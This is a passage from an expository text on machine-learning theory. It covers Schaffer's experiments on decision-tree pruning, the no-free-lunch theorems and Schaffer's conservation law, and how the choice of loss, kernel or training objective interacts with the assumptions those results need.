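Schaffer's problems had five attributes, each true or false with equal probability, which makes 32 possible inputs. In each trial both strategies learned from the same 50 cases, and each label had a 10% chance of being wrong. Each experiment had 25 trials. He calculated the exact accuracy of every tree on new cases with the same noise, so no tree could score above 0.9. The accuracies below are averages over the trials in which the two trees differed in accuracy.

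| Target | Trials that differed | Won by pruning | Accuracy with pruning | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ | 18 | 18 | 0.900 | 0.824 |
| A₁ or (A₂ and A₃) | 17 | 16 | 0.854 | 0.796 |
| Parity of all five | 5 | 0 | 0.595 | 0.645 |

When the class equalled the first attribute, the pruning strategy found the correct tree in 22 of the 25 trials and the other strategy found it in four. On the second target, the pruning strategy found it in 12 trials and the other strategy in one. Published studies of pruning had reported similar results.

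The results reversed when the target was parity, which is true when an odd number of the five attributes are true. Someone who knows four of the attributes knows nothing about the class, so a correct tree needs all 32 leaves, and merging two neighbouring leaves makes the tree wrong on one of them. Two evenly matched strategies would produce a 5–0 result in that direction only about 3% of the time.

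Averaged over all 25 trials, pruning raised accuracy by about 5.5 percentage points on the first target and 3.9 on the second, and lowered it by 1.0 on parity. The loss was smaller than the gains, but its size doesn't matter for judging whether pruning has inherent merit, because a method with inherent merit should not reliably lose in any domain.

### More noise and random targets

Pruning might have helped if the parity data had been noisier, so Schaffer varied the share of wrong labels from 5% to 30%. He did this first with parity, and then with a new target for each trial, drawn at random from all 2³² (about 4.3 billion) functions of the five attributes. The advantage in this table is the average over all 25 trials, in percentage points.

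| Wrong labels | Parity: won by unpruned tree | Parity: advantage | Random targets: won by unpruned tree | Random targets: advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 of 3 | 1.6 | 3 of 3 | 1.9 |
| 10% | 5 of 5 | 1.0 | 4 of 5 | 0.9 |
| 15% | 8 of 8 | 3.9 | 10 of 11 | 2.3 |
| 20% | 6 of 8 | 1.6 | 11 of 12 | 3.4 |
| 25% | 17 of 17 | 4.7 | 12 of 13 | 2.9 |
| 30% | 16 of 17 | 2.7 | 13 of 16 | 2.1 |

The unpruned tree was more accurate in 108 of the 118 trials in which the accuracies differed. With more label noise, the two strategies' results differed more often, and the unpruned tree was still more accurate in most of those cases. The advantage must eventually disappear, because when 50% of the labels are wrong, neither strategy can do better than chance.

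The results on random targets show that parity was not an exception. At most one function in 13,000 ignores at least one of the five attributes, so targets like the first two are extremely rare among all functions, though Schaffer did not conclude that they are rare in practice. He took pruning's good record as a sign that researchers had applied it to a small and special class of problems.

### Why pruning cannot help when all functions are equally likely

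Schaffer also gave a proof for the random targets. It covers every method that grows a tree to fit the data, labels each leaf with the majority class of its training cases, and sometimes prunes the tree in a way that changes a prediction. Most well-known pruning methods fit this description.

1. Write the target as a table with one row for each input. Making all functions equally likely is the same as filling in the class column by flipping a fair coin for every row.
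2. The flips are independent, so a training case carries information about its own row and no other. Even a thousand cases in the second row leave the first row at 50:50.
3. As long as labels are right more often than wrong, the best prediction for a row is the commonest label among the training cases with that input. If the input never occurred in training, either prediction has an even chance.
4. If a leaf covers several rows and must give them all one prediction, the best choice is the majority label among the leaf's own cases.
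5. The unpruned tree already makes this choice at every leaf. For the inputs in that leaf, pruning either keeps the prediction, which has no effect, or reverses it, which lowers the expected accuracy.

Suppose 10% of labels are wrong and only one training case has a certain input. If that case is labelled "true", the target for that input is true with probability 0.9, even if all the neighbouring inputs are labelled "false". A pruned tree that predicts "false" there because of the neighbours has only a 10% chance of matching the target.

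Schaffer described the argument as not fully formal, and its fourth step needs a condition. For example, a leaf might cover three equally likely inputs, the first with five "true" cases and the other two with two "false" cases each. The majority label is "true", but "false" is probably right for two of the three inputs. The step is sound if all the cases in a leaf agree, or if the leaf covers only one input. A fully grown tree rarely has any other kind of leaf, because the program would have kept splitting it.

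The proof holds for any number of attributes and training cases, and for any distribution of inputs that is the same in training and testing. The size of the loss varies, because pruning does harm only on inputs that occurred in training. On the rest, both trees have a 50% chance of being right. With 50 random training cases and 32 possible inputs, about 80% of the inputs occur at least once. With 100 attributes, almost no new case would repeat a training input, and both strategies would score close to 50%.

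The independent coin flips make the proof short, but Schaffer argued that the result does not depend on them. Pruning also lowers average accuracy under other distributions if complex targets are common enough. He thought the essential question was whether the person using the learner has reason to expect simple targets.

### The same target in another encoding

The size of the tree a target needs depends on the attributes that describe the inputs. Suppose B₁ is the same as A₁, and each later Bᵢ is true when an odd number of the first i original attributes are true. The five new attributes distinguish the same 32 inputs, but the parity target is now just B₅. With these attributes, pruning would do better, for the same reason it did when the class equalled A₁.

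Schaffer then took the target A₁, raised the share of wrong labels to 20%, and used a new random encoding of the inputs in every trial. The pruned and unpruned trees differed in accuracy in seven trials, and the unpruned tree was more accurate in all seven. Random encodings did not always favor the unpruned tree. They shuffle the inputs but cannot change how many of the 32 belong to the class "true", and this number determined which strategy did better.

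| Inputs in the class "true" | Won by unpruned tree | Accuracy with pruning | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 of 7 | 0.602 | 0.655 |
| 20 | 5 of 12 | 0.614 | 0.600 |
| 24 | 7 of 21 | 0.672 | 0.651 |
| 28 | 0 of 19 | 0.716 | 0.637 |
| 32 | 0 of 22 | 0.777 | 0.638 |

If nearly all inputs belong to one class, a small tree is close to correct in any encoding. Schaffer matched the target "A₁ or (A₂ and A₃)" to the row for functions that are true for 24 inputs. The target is actually true for 20, but pruning had the higher average accuracy in the rows for both 20 and 24. About 78% of all functions are true for between 13 and 19 inputs, which explains why the random targets favoured the unpruned tree.

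A preference for small trees is therefore also a preference for whatever the chosen attributes make easy to express. In applications, people usually choose attributes they expect to be informative, so actual encodings are far from random. This choice helps explain why pruning succeeds, but it reflects domain knowledge that the designer supplied before training.

### Errors in the attributes

The proof assumes that only the labels are noisy. To test the effect of attribute errors, Schaffer returned to random targets with 20% wrong labels and added three kinds of attribute noise. Under all three, each attribute was wrong 20% of the time in both training and new cases. The kinds differed in how errors in different attributes coincided, and so in how often all five attributes were recorded correctly.

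| Attribute noise | All five values right | Trials that differed | Won by pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each attribute flips independently, with probability 0.2 | 33% | 20 | 14 |
| All five flip together, with probability 0.2 | 80% | 15 | 8 |
| A random input replaces the true one, with probability 0.4 | 61% | 14 | 3 |

Independent errors undermine the second step of the proof. In 41% of cases exactly one attribute is wrong, so a case recorded in one row often belongs to a neighbouring row. Neighbouring rows then carry information about each other, so a leaf that pools them can predict better. If all five attributes flip together, the misplaced cases come from the input with the opposite value of every attribute, which is rarely in the same leaf. Replacing the whole input at random has almost the same effect as adding label noise, which the proof already covers.

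This experiment gives only weak evidence that independent errors favour pruning. If the two strategies were equally good, a given one would still win 14 or more times in 20 about 6% of the time, and the average accuracies were 0.528 and 0.521, little better than guessing. But an earlier paper, Schaffer's *When Does Overfitting Decrease Prediction Accuracy in Induced Decision Trees*, points to the same conclusion. It works through what Schaffer believed was the smallest problem in which overfitting can arise. Imaginary snails have one horn or two, and prefer either apple mash or banana mash. Two one-horned snails preferred apple and one two-horned snail preferred banana. A simple rule predicts apple for every snail, while a complex rule predicts apple for snails with one horn and banana for those with two.

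If all combinations of true preference rates are equally likely beforehand, the complex rule is right about 71% of the time and the simple rule about 54%. The simple rule does better when the two kinds of snail have similar preference rates. When 60% of one-horned and 80% of two-horned snails prefer apple, choosing the simple rule in such dilemmas gives an average accuracy of 57.3%, against 56.0% for the complex rule. Schaffer calculated which strategy wins for every pair of rates. Even extreme label noise barely enlarged the region where the simple rule wins. Errors in the horn count enlarged it greatly, and when about 20% of the counts were wrong, the two strategies' winning regions were similar in size.

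Attribute noise can therefore justify pruning, but only if we know that the domain has the right kind of noise. Schaffer gave medicine as a case where such noise may be absent. Doctors normally measure a patient's vital signs correctly, but diagnosis is difficult because these signs do not fully determine the illness.

### Four arguments for an inherent advantage

Supporters of pruning could also appeal to theory. Schaffer accepted the mathematics in each case but denied that it led to their conclusion.

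In a 1987 paper named after Occam's razor, the maxim that favours simple explanations, Blumer and colleagues proved that if a learner considers only a few hypotheses, its accuracy on the training data will probably carry over to new cases. This makes a small tree's accuracy easier to predict, but it doesn't show that a larger tree with a better fit would have lower expected accuracy. The proof also depends only on how few hypotheses there are, so it holds for any equally small set, simple or not, including the rigged class of cubics on the 19-hour clock.

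Breiman and colleagues, who designed CART, often saw error fall quickly as a tree grew and then slowly rise again. To explain this, they divided the error into a part due to a poor partition of the inputs, which they called bias in the statistical sense, and a part due to wrong classes at the leaves, which they called variance. They proved that bias cannot rise as the tree grows and that variance stays below a certain bound. But to explain why error rises again, they would also have had to show that variance at some point rises faster than bias falls. This can't be proved in general, because on random targets a finer partition lowers the expected error.

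The minimum description length method seemed to offer a more principled penalty. Barron and Cover proved in 1991 that it leads to the true model as the amount of data grows without limit, but their proof gives little guidance on which tree to choose after 50 cases. Quinlan and Rivest, who had adapted the method to decision trees, themselves said that it was equivalent to assuming a particular prior, so how well it works depends on how well that prior suits the domain.

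Cross-validation tests trees on cases that were not used to grow them, but it takes those cases from the same training set that the other strategy uses in full. Schaffer agreed that choosing between trees with truly fresh data improves the expected result in every domain. With random targets and noisy labels, however, any cross-validation method that sometimes rejects the best-fitting tree will lower expected accuracy. Schaffer (1993) extended this point to choices between whole learning methods in *Selecting a Classification Method by Cross-Validation*.

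Schaffer also questioned the common intuition that a learner must overfit if it fits noisy data as closely as it can. The usual methods cannot grow a decision tree with more than five leaves from five training cases. If the correct tree has 50 leaves, the learner's tree is too small even before pruning, however noisy the data are.

### Sparse data and real data

Schaffer (1992), in *Sparse Data and the Effect of Overfitting Avoidance in Decision Tree Induction*, argued that whether pruning helps depends on how much data there is relative to the complexity of the target, and that with sparse data it is often better not to prune. He showed the effect first in an artificial domain and then on more realistic data from the public UCI repository. This is compatible with the formula λ = σ²/(nτ²), which gives the penalty more weight when there are fewer data, because the formula assumes that the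 prior is correct. If the target is much more complex than the penalty implies, a small sample already produces too simple a tree, and the penalty makes the error worse.

A second study, *Deconstructing the Digit Recognition Problem* (Schaffer, 1992), showed that the value of pruning depends on the problem. It used variations of the task on which CART's designers had demonstrated their method, in which the learner has to name a digit from the seven lights of a faulty display. The original task suits pruning because a nearly optimal tree has only ten leaves, against 128 for a full tree, and because each light fails independently of the others.

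These studies partly answer the objection that the 1993 experiments used artificial problems. In a note to the 1993 paper, Schaffer reported that CART's pruning had by then lowered accuracy in important cases from a standard collection of real data. The small number of trials is a less serious weakness than it looks. The first parity result rests on five trials, but in the full parity series the unpruned tree did better in 55 of the 58 trials that showed a difference. The result for random targets is proved, so it doesn't depend on trials.

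Murphy and Pazzani, in *Exploring the Decision Forest*, tested the preference for small trees in another way. They built every tree that fitted a noise-free training set perfectly, so none had an advantage in fit. Their main target was "(X and Y and Z) or (A and B)", and its smallest correct tree has eight tests. They trained on 20 of the 32 inputs and tested on the other 12. Trees with seven tests made fewer errors on average than trees with six, and trees with five made fewer than trees with four, but beyond seven the error rose steadily up to 16. When the target was a single attribute or "A and B", the smallest trees were the most accurate. The best size for predicting new inputs therefore depended on the target. A moderate preference for small trees still helped on the main target, where the smaller of two randomly chosen trees was more likely to be the better one.

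Schaffer's examples include domains where pruning helps and domains where it hurts, so it has no universal advantage. His explanation of pruning's published successes is less secure. He attributed them entirely to the researchers' choice of test problems, yet he also granted that pruning often works well in practice and did not advise anyone to abandon it. If simple relationships are common wherever people apply decision trees, those successes reflect the world as well as the choice of tests. Analyzing the case where all functions are equally likely cannot settle whether simple relationships are common in practice, and *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) calls the uniform prior behind such results unmotivated. Schaffer's argument is also about the penalty, and both of his strategies used the same loss, so his experiments leave open whether one loss could be better than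 another in every domain.

Wolpert (1993), in *On Overfitting Avoidance as Bias*, formally proved Schaffer's claims valid but warned that some of the experiments need cautious interpretation. For example, in the random-target experiments with noisy labels, the unpruned tree has the higher expected accuracy only because most test inputs had already occurred in training. If the score counted only inputs absent from the training data, the two strategies would have the same expected accuracy. Schaffer generalised this tie in 1994 as a "conservation law", and the no-free-lunch theorems describe the same situation.

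## Do the no-free-lunch theorems rule out a best objective?

An example with three inputs shows why all methods tie on unseen inputs when every target counts equally. Suppose the only inputs are 1, 2 and 3, and a target labels each one 0 or 1, so there are 2³ = 8 targets. A learner receives the correct labels of inputs 1 and 2 and has to predict the label of input 3.

Two cost functions each add 0.1 times a penalty to the average zero-one loss on the two training examples. The ones penalty counts the inputs that a hypothesis labels 1, and the changes penalty counts how often the label changes from one input to the next. Under both cost functions, a hypothesis that gets a training label wrong has a cost of at least 0.5. If both training labels are 1, only the hypotheses 110 and 111 fit. Their costs are 0.2 and 0.3 with the ones penalty, so the learner predicts 0 for input 3. With the changes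 penalty their costs are 0.1 and 0, so it predicts 1. Whatever the training labels are, the learner predicts 0 for input 3 with the ones penalty and repeats the label of input 2 with the changes penalty.

| Target | Prediction with ones penalty | Prediction with changes penalty | Which is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | both |
| 001 | 0 | 0 | neither |
| 010 | 0 | 1 | ones penalty |
| 011 | 0 | 1 | changes penalty |
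| 100 | 0 | 0 | both |
| 101 | 0 | 0 | neither |
| 110 | 0 | 1 | ones penalty |
| 111 | 0 | 1 | changes penalty |

Each cost function gives the right answer for four targets. They disagree on four, and each is right on two of those. No other cost function would do better, because the two training labels have four possible combinations, and each leaves two possible targets, one for each answer. Any fixed rule, even predicting the opposite of input 2's label, is therefore right for exactly four of the eight targets.

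### The general theorem

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved a general version of this tie for off-training-set error, which is the error rate on inputs that are not in the training data. In the simplest case, labels are free of noise, there are n inputs and k possible labels, and the training set covers m of the inputs. A counting argument then shows that every learner has an off-training-set error of 1 − 1/k when averaged evenly over all kⁿ targets.

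1. Put targets that agree on every training input into the same group. Each group contains kⁿ⁻ᵐ targets.
2. All the targets in a group produce the same training data, so the learner outputs the same hypothesis for all of them.
3. Take any unseen input. The group contains every combination of labels for the unseen inputs, so whichever label the hypothesis predicts here is right for exactly 1/k of the group.
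4. The learner is therefore wrong at this input for a share 1 − 1/k of the group. The same holds for every unseen input, every group and every choice of training inputs, so it also holds on average.

The proof does not depend on how the learner arrived at its hypothesis. As Ebtekar and colleagues point out, it applies even to learners that fit the training data badly.

Under equal weighting, no learner is more consistent than another either. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* uses the example of predicting whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty from three yes-or-no features, which make eight kinds of bowl. If a learner has tried six kinds, there are four ways to label the other two. Any learner gets both right in one of these cases, one right in two cases, and neither right in the last. Learners that update as they go are also equally consistent. Suppose someone predicts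 the oatmeal on each of three mornings from the mornings before. There are 128 rules for making these predictions and eight possible histories. Each rule is perfect in one history, makes one mistake in three others, makes two mistakes in another three, and is wrong every time in the last.

### From learners to cost functions

The theorem compares learners, meaning fixed maps from data to hypotheses. A cost function, a hypothesis space and a search procedure together define such a map. Replacing squared error with cross-entropy, changing λ or dropping the penalty produces a different map with the same average performance. If the search starts from random weights, the map gives each hypothesis a probability, which Wolpert's version of the theorem allows.

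In the theorem, zero-one loss is the evaluation measure, and the training loss can be anything. The theorem therefore applies to a classifier trained on cross-entropy and judged by its mistakes, and also to a learner that maximises its cost instead of minimising it. That learner would do terribly on the training inputs, but off-training-set error excludes them.

It follows that, by this measure of error, no cost function can pass the test of inherent merit based on Schaffer's coin. A domain can consist of a single target, so a cost function A that passed the test against B would be no worse than B on any target and better on at least one. Its average over all targets would then be better than B's, which contradicts the theorem.

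Two learners with equal averages can still differ in how they win. In a modified version of the example, the training set consists of two of the three inputs, drawn at random, and the inputs form a ring, so each neighbours the other two. If the training labels agree, the learner with the changes penalty predicts the same label for the third input. If the labels differ, both predictions incur the same penalty, and we can have the learner break the tie by predicting 0. The learner with the ones penalty still always predicts 0.

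| Number of 1s in the target | Number of targets | Accuracy with ones penalty | Accuracy with changes penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 3 | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 3 | 33% | 0% |
| 3 | 1 | 0% | 100% |

Both penalties average 50% over the eight targets. But the changes penalty wins by 100 percentage points on one target, while the ones penalty wins by only 33 points on each of three. Someone who mainly wants to avoid falling far behind the alternative would choose the changes penalty. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) notes that the theorems allow lopsided comparisons like this, and speculates that such comparisons might eventually justify some common methods.

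### Schaffer's conservation law

Schaffer (1994), in *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance*, expressed the trade-off as a balance. If performance is measured from the level of chance, positive performance in some learning situations must be offset by an equal amount of negative performance in others. Harris (2001), in *Information Gain Versus Gain Ratio*, gives a formal version for two learners, A and B:

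∫ [acc_A(V) − acc_B(V)] dV = 0.

V lists, for each input, the probability that its label is 1, and acc is a learner's expected accuracy on unseen inputs. The integral runs over every possible list, so it includes noisy targets, whereas the count above included only targets whose probabilities are all 0 or 1. The set of inputs, their frequencies, and the number of training examples are fixed, and there must be too few examples to cover every input.

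The predictions balance for the same reason as before. Let v be the probability that input 3 has the label 1. Predicting 1 is right with probability v and predicting 0 with probability 1 − v, and both average one half as v ranges evenly from 0 to 1. The labels of inputs 1 and 2 do not help predict the label of input 3, because the integral gives equal weight to every combination of v and the other probabilities.

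The law holds for each distribution of inputs separately, so it still applies when we know what the inputs look like. A spam filter's designer who knew exactly which emails people send would still have no reason to prefer one cost function over another without some assumption about how being spam depends on an email's contents.

The law does not identify the situations in which a given learner wins. Harris tried to identify them for two scores that tree-growing programs use to choose the next split. Each score acts as the objective for a single step of the search. Information gain measures how much a split reduces uncertainty about the class. Gain ratio divides this by a number that grows as the split breaks the cases into more groups. In a contraceptive-use survey of 1,473 cases, the number of children had the highest information gain, 0.113, and the wife's age had only 0.045. In a random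 sample of ten cases, age came first with 0.771, because few women in the sample shared an age. Gain ratio corrected for this and selected the wife's education. But gain ratio also favours lopsided trees, so Harris expected information gain to do better when all the attributes are about equally informative.

### Matching the learner to the domain

Wolpert also derived a formula for the error in any domain, whether or not its targets are equally likely. In terms of expected error, it is

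E(C | d) = Σ_h Σ_f P(h | d) P(f | d) C(f, h, d).

Here d is the training data, and C(f, h, d) is the off-training-set error of hypothesis h when the target is f. P(h | d) describes only the learner and is the probability that it outputs h after receiving d. P(f | d) is a property of the domain, the probability that the target is f given the same data. Wolpert calls the formula an inner product, which multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. The expected error is low when the learner gives high probability to hypotheses that agree with the probable targets on unseen inputs.

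In the three-input example, suppose that, given certain training labels, input 3 has label 1 with probability p and the learner predicts 1 with probability q. The formula gives an expected error of p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). If p is one half, the expected error is one half for every q, which is the no-free-lunch result. For any other p, it depends on q.

| Domain | Error with ones penalty | Error with changes penalty |
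|---|---|---|
| All eight targets equally likely | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Each label is 1 with probability 0.1, independently | **0.10** | 0.18 |
| Input 1's label is a fair coin flip, and each later label matches the one before with probability 0.8 | 0.50 | **0.20** |

No learner can be the best in both of the last two domains. When input 2 has the label 1, the better prediction for input 3 is 0 in the domain where ones are rare and 1 in the domain where neighbours tend to match.

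A cost function can suit a domain without accurately describing its probabilities. If the outcome is 1 with probability p = 0.8, a learner that predicts 1 at random in 80% of cases has an expected error of 0.32, while one that always predicts 1 has an expected error of 0.20.

The formula states precisely how an objective's success depends on its bias suiting the domain. But it follows from the rules of probability and holds for every learner in every domain, so it cannot show that any particular success was narrow. It would hold equally for a cost function that suited almost every domain people meet and for one that suited a single benchmark.

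### Choosing an objective by testing it

In practice, people choose between cost functions by trying them on held-out data. An example from Wolpert shows that the theorem still applies when they do. Two scientists choose from the same fixed list of learning methods. One uses cross-validation, picking the method with the lowest error on held-out examples, while the other uses "anti-cross-validation", picking the method with the highest. Because the list is fixed, each scientist's procedure is a fixed map from data to hypotheses, so their off-training-set errors are equal when averaged evenly over all targets.

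A simplified version works with the three inputs. Each cost function is given the label of input 1 and used to predict the label of input 2, and the result determines which cost function will predict input 3. If both training labels are 1, the changes penalty predicts input 2 correctly and the ones penalty does not. The cross-validator therefore predicts 1 for input 3 and the anti-cross-validator predicts 0. In all other cases they make the same prediction, provided they break ties in the same way. The cross-validator does better than the anti-cross-validator if the target is 111 and worse if it is 110.

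Almost nobody would choose anti-cross-validation, and Wolpert concedes that targets for which it wins are hard to construct. He infers that scientists implicitly assume something about which targets are likely and how they relate to the methods on the list. He adds that nobody has stated this assumption mathematically, although researchers constantly debate more explicit ones, such as a preference for smooth targets. The example can also be read as a warning that the uniform average is a poor guide to practice, because it ranks testing a theory no higher than doing the opposite of what the tests recommend.

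A long record of past successes does not remove the difficulty. Ebtekar and colleagues prove a version of the theorem for learning from earlier problems. Suppose someone has worked through 100 problems with three inputs each, learned every target completely, and found that neighbours matched in all of them. If all sequences of targets are equally likely, each of the eight possible targets is still equally likely to come next. Ebtekar and colleagues apply the same reasoning to evolution. In their toy model, each creature's genes fix its response to every input, and only creatures that respond correctly survive. If the first generation contains all possible response rules in equal numbers, the creatures that survive three days do no better than chance on a new input on the fourth.

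A similar result holds for noise, and many losses correspond to noise models. According to an abstract quoted on the website *No Free Lunch Theorems*, Magdon-Ismail showed in 2000 that if all targets are equally likely and the noise is added to the true value, no finite data set can change a prior over kinds of noise. With one measurement per input, any surprising value could come from the target instead of the noise, so using the data to determine whether squared error or absolute error suits the noise better requires some assumption about the target.

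### Another meaning of "cost function"

*No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997), the most famous no-free-lunch paper, uses "cost function" to mean the problem being solved rather than a learning objective. It studies algorithms that search for the best of many candidates, such as the shortest route through a set of cities. In that example, the cost function is the rule that gives each route its length. The paper proves that all search algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all possible cost functions, if one counts only the number of different candidates each algorithm has examined.

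The eight functions from the example also illustrate this. Suppose a program has to find an input with the value 1 and may look at two of the three inputs. It succeeds for six of the eight functions whichever inputs it looks at, even if its second choice depends on what it found first.

Applied to neural network training, the 1997 theorem would compare how well different search methods find low-cost weights, averaged over every possible assignment of costs to weights. It does not compare squared error with cross-entropy as ways of learning a target, so it is the wrong theorem to cite as proof that no training objective is best. The 1996 theorem does support a conclusion of that kind.

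The two theorems have the same structure, and Wolpert and Macready derive a corresponding formula for search, in which an algorithm's performance depends on how well it fits the probabilities of the problems. They suggest that years of research on the shortest-route problem have produced algorithms that fit the routes researchers care about. They also acknowledge that the formula is hard to use for designing algorithms, because even a plausible distribution of problems is often difficult to write down.

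### A fixed budget in kernel regression

An average over all targets gives little information about any particular learner because so many of the targets have no pattern. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021) proved a more informative trade-off for kernel regression in *The Eigenlearning Framework*. Kernel regression extends the training answers to new inputs using a kernel K(x, x′), which measures how similar two inputs are. The method is relevant to neural networks because extremely wide ones, trained on squared error, make the same predictions as kernel regression with a certain kernel.

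Every kernel has a set of eigenfunctions, which are basic patterns that can be added together to make any target. For points on a circle and a kernel that treats all directions alike, they are waves of different frequencies. Each has an eigenvalue, and the kernel favours patterns with large ones. Simon and colleagues define the learnability of a target as the average product of the target and the learned function, with the target scaled so that its average square is 1. The learnability of an eigenfunction φᵢ lies between 0, when the learner has picked up nothing of it, and 1, when it has learned it completely. With n training examples and no penalty,

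Σᵢ L(φᵢ) = n.

For a finite set of equally likely inputs, the proof takes one line. The learned function is the target multiplied by the matrix K_XD K_DD⁻¹ S, where S picks out the training inputs, K_DD holds the similarities among them, and K_XD holds their similarities to all inputs. The sum of the learnabilities is the trace of this matrix, the sum of its diagonal entries. A trace stays the same when the first factor moves to the end, so

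tr(K_XD K_DD⁻¹ S) = tr(K_DD⁻¹ S K_XD) = tr(K_DD⁻¹ K_DD) = n.

Simon and colleagues illustrate the law with ten points on a circle, using each of the ten eigenfunctions as a target. If four points are labeled, the learnabilities add up to 4 and average 0.4, whichever kernel the learner uses. A target with learnability L has an expected squared error of at least (1 − L)², so a learnability of 0.4 means an expected error of at least 0.36, compared with 1 for always predicting zero. The learnabilities added up to the number of labeled points exactly for kernel regression and approximately for real networks of four designs.

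The choice of kernel affects only how this budget is divided among the patterns. To a good approximation, the learnability of a pattern φᵢ is L(φᵢ) = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ), where λᵢ is its eigenvalue and κ is a number that is the same for all patterns and falls as the training set grows. Patterns with eigenvalues of 9κ, κ and κ/9 have learnabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Raising one eigenvalue makes that pattern easier to learn and can only make the others harder. Simon and colleagues also use their framework to extend an earlier proof that parity, the target on which pruning did worse than not pruning in Schaffer's experiments, is hard for a broad class of kernels to learn.

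Adding a squared penalty to the cost reduces the total learnability to less than n, but the penalty can still help by making the learner less prone to fitting noise. Learnability is not the same as accuracy, so kernels with equal total learnability can have different average squared errors. *A first-principles theory of neural network generalization* (Simon, 2021) states that its theory applies only to squared error, so the law can compare kernels, which depend on a network's design, but not losses.

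### What the theorems leave open

None of these theorems implies that all targets are equally likely in the real world. Wolpert wrote in 2020 that they should "in no sense" be taken to advocate such a distribution, which he uses to compare algorithms. Wolpert and Macready are certain that the problems practitioners face are not evenly distributed. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) describes the world of the theorems as one in which each input's label is independent of all the others, and concludes that no real machine-learning problem belongs to it. Rao, Gordon and Spears (1995), in *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?*, accept Schaffer's law but argue that his way of adding up performance is relevant only in a uniformly random universe.

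Wolpert answers such objections by arguing that an uneven distribution does not by itself justify any particular learner. He proved that the tie returns when one averages over all possible distributions of targets, so in a sense as many distributions favour A as favour B. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* objects that this average gives every distribution equal weight without a reason, just as the earlier average did with targets. Both points seem right. A designer who knows only that the world has some structure does not know which cost function will exploit it, but an average over all imaginable structures is no evidence against a cost function with a good record.

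The same paper also derives a weaker result that doesn't need a uniform average. Every learner that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another learner does well. In the example, a learner that always predicts 0 for input 3 fails on the target 111, while one that repeats the label of input 2 succeeds. This rules out a cost function that is best in every conceivable domain, but one could still be best in all the domains that people actually encounter.

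## Which assumptions do the no-free-lunch theorems need?

The tie in the three-input example depends on scoring each prediction as simply right or wrong. Suppose instead that a learner may predict any number from 0 to 1 for input 3, and that the evaluation measure is squared error. If the label is equally likely to be 0 or 1, a prediction g has an expected cost of

½g² + ½(1 − g)² = ¼ + (g − ½)².

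Predicting 0.5 has an average cost of 0.25 over the eight targets, while predicting 0 or 1 has an average cost of 0.5. A learner that ignores its data and always predicts 0.5 therefore has a lower average cost than the learner with the ones penalty or the learner with the changes penalty.

Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, explains what the theorem requires of a loss. The strong form requires each possible value of the loss to occur for the same number of answers, whatever the prediction. Zero-one loss meets this condition because every prediction is right for one label and wrong for all the others. A weaker form, which covers only average losses, requires the losses of every prediction to add up to the same total over all possible answers. Absolute error meets this condition when the answers are 0 and 1, because the losses of a prediction g are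 g and 1 − g, which add up to 1. It fails when the answer can be any number. For example, if all answers from 0 to 10 are equally likely, predicting 5 gives an average error of 2.5 and predicting 0 gives an average error of 5. Cross-entropy fails even with two labels, since a predicted probability of 0.5 gives an average loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.9 gives 1.20.

Wolpert (1995) had already pointed out in a working paper that losses such as squared error create "a priori distinctions", meaning that some learners do better on the even average before seeing any data. He made these distinctions the subject of the second of his two 1996 papers, *The Existence of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*.

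These distinctions do not reflect how well a learner learns from data. Wolpert also showed that every learner has the same average cost as its "randomized" version, which in effect makes the same guesses equally often but pairs them with the data at random. Suppose a learner predicts 0.9 for input 3 when input 2 has the label 1, and 0.1 when it has the label 0. Its predictions are always 0.4 away from one half, so its average cost is 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41. Swapping the two predictions or choosing between them by flipping a coin gives the same cost, because the even average depends only on the distance from one half.

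### Averaging several predictions

Averaging a learner's predictions reduces its expected squared error whether or not all possible targets are weighted equally. Suppose a network starts training from random weights, and two runs predict 0.6 and 1 for the same input. If the right answer is 1, their squared errors average 0.08, while the averaged prediction, 0.8, has a squared error of 0.04. If the right answer is 0, the two figures are 0.68 and 0.64. The reduction is 0.04 in both cases because it equals the variance of the predictions, which does not depend on the answer.

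Averaging is therefore never worse under squared error than using one run at random, and it is better whenever the runs disagree. By the test from Schaffer's coin, this advantage is intrinsic, like that of the extra flips. The same guarantee holds for averaging under cross-entropy, but not for voting under zero-one loss. The majority vote of three independent learners is right 64.8% of the time if each learner is right 60% of the time, but only 35.2% of the time if each is right 40% of the time.

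Always predicting 0.5 fails the same test, because a learner that predicts only 0 or 1 has a lower squared error wherever it is right more than 75% of the time. The advantage of averaging also doesn't favour any particular training objective, since a designer can average networks trained on any cost function.

One training loss can still outperform another because it better suits the evaluation measure. Suppose a share q of a certain kind of email is spam, and squared error is the evaluation measure for a filter's predicted probabilities. With unlimited data, a filter trained on cross-entropy predicts q, and its expected squared error is q(1 − q). A filter trained on absolute error predicts 0 or 1, whichever is nearer to q, and its expected squared error is the smaller of q and 1 − q. That is never less than q(1 − q), so cross-entropy does at least as well for every q.

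With little data, the domain matters again. If the training set has only three such emails, a model trained with cross-entropy predicts the share of spam among the three, and a model trained with absolute error predicts the majority label.

| True share of spam | Expected squared error after training on cross-entropy | After training on absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | **0.280** | 0.386 |
| 0.99 | 0.0132 | **0.0103** |

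### Test inputs that also occur in training

The theorem uses off-training-set error, while most of learning theory uses the standard error, which covers every input the source can produce, including those already seen in training. Baxter (1999), in *Some observations concerning Off Training Set (OTS) error*, objected that off-training-set error changes the test whenever the training set changes. If the distribution of test inputs is fixed in advance, the theorem holds only when training and testing can never share an input. Baxter compared that condition to training a network to recognise faces by showing it handwritten characters.

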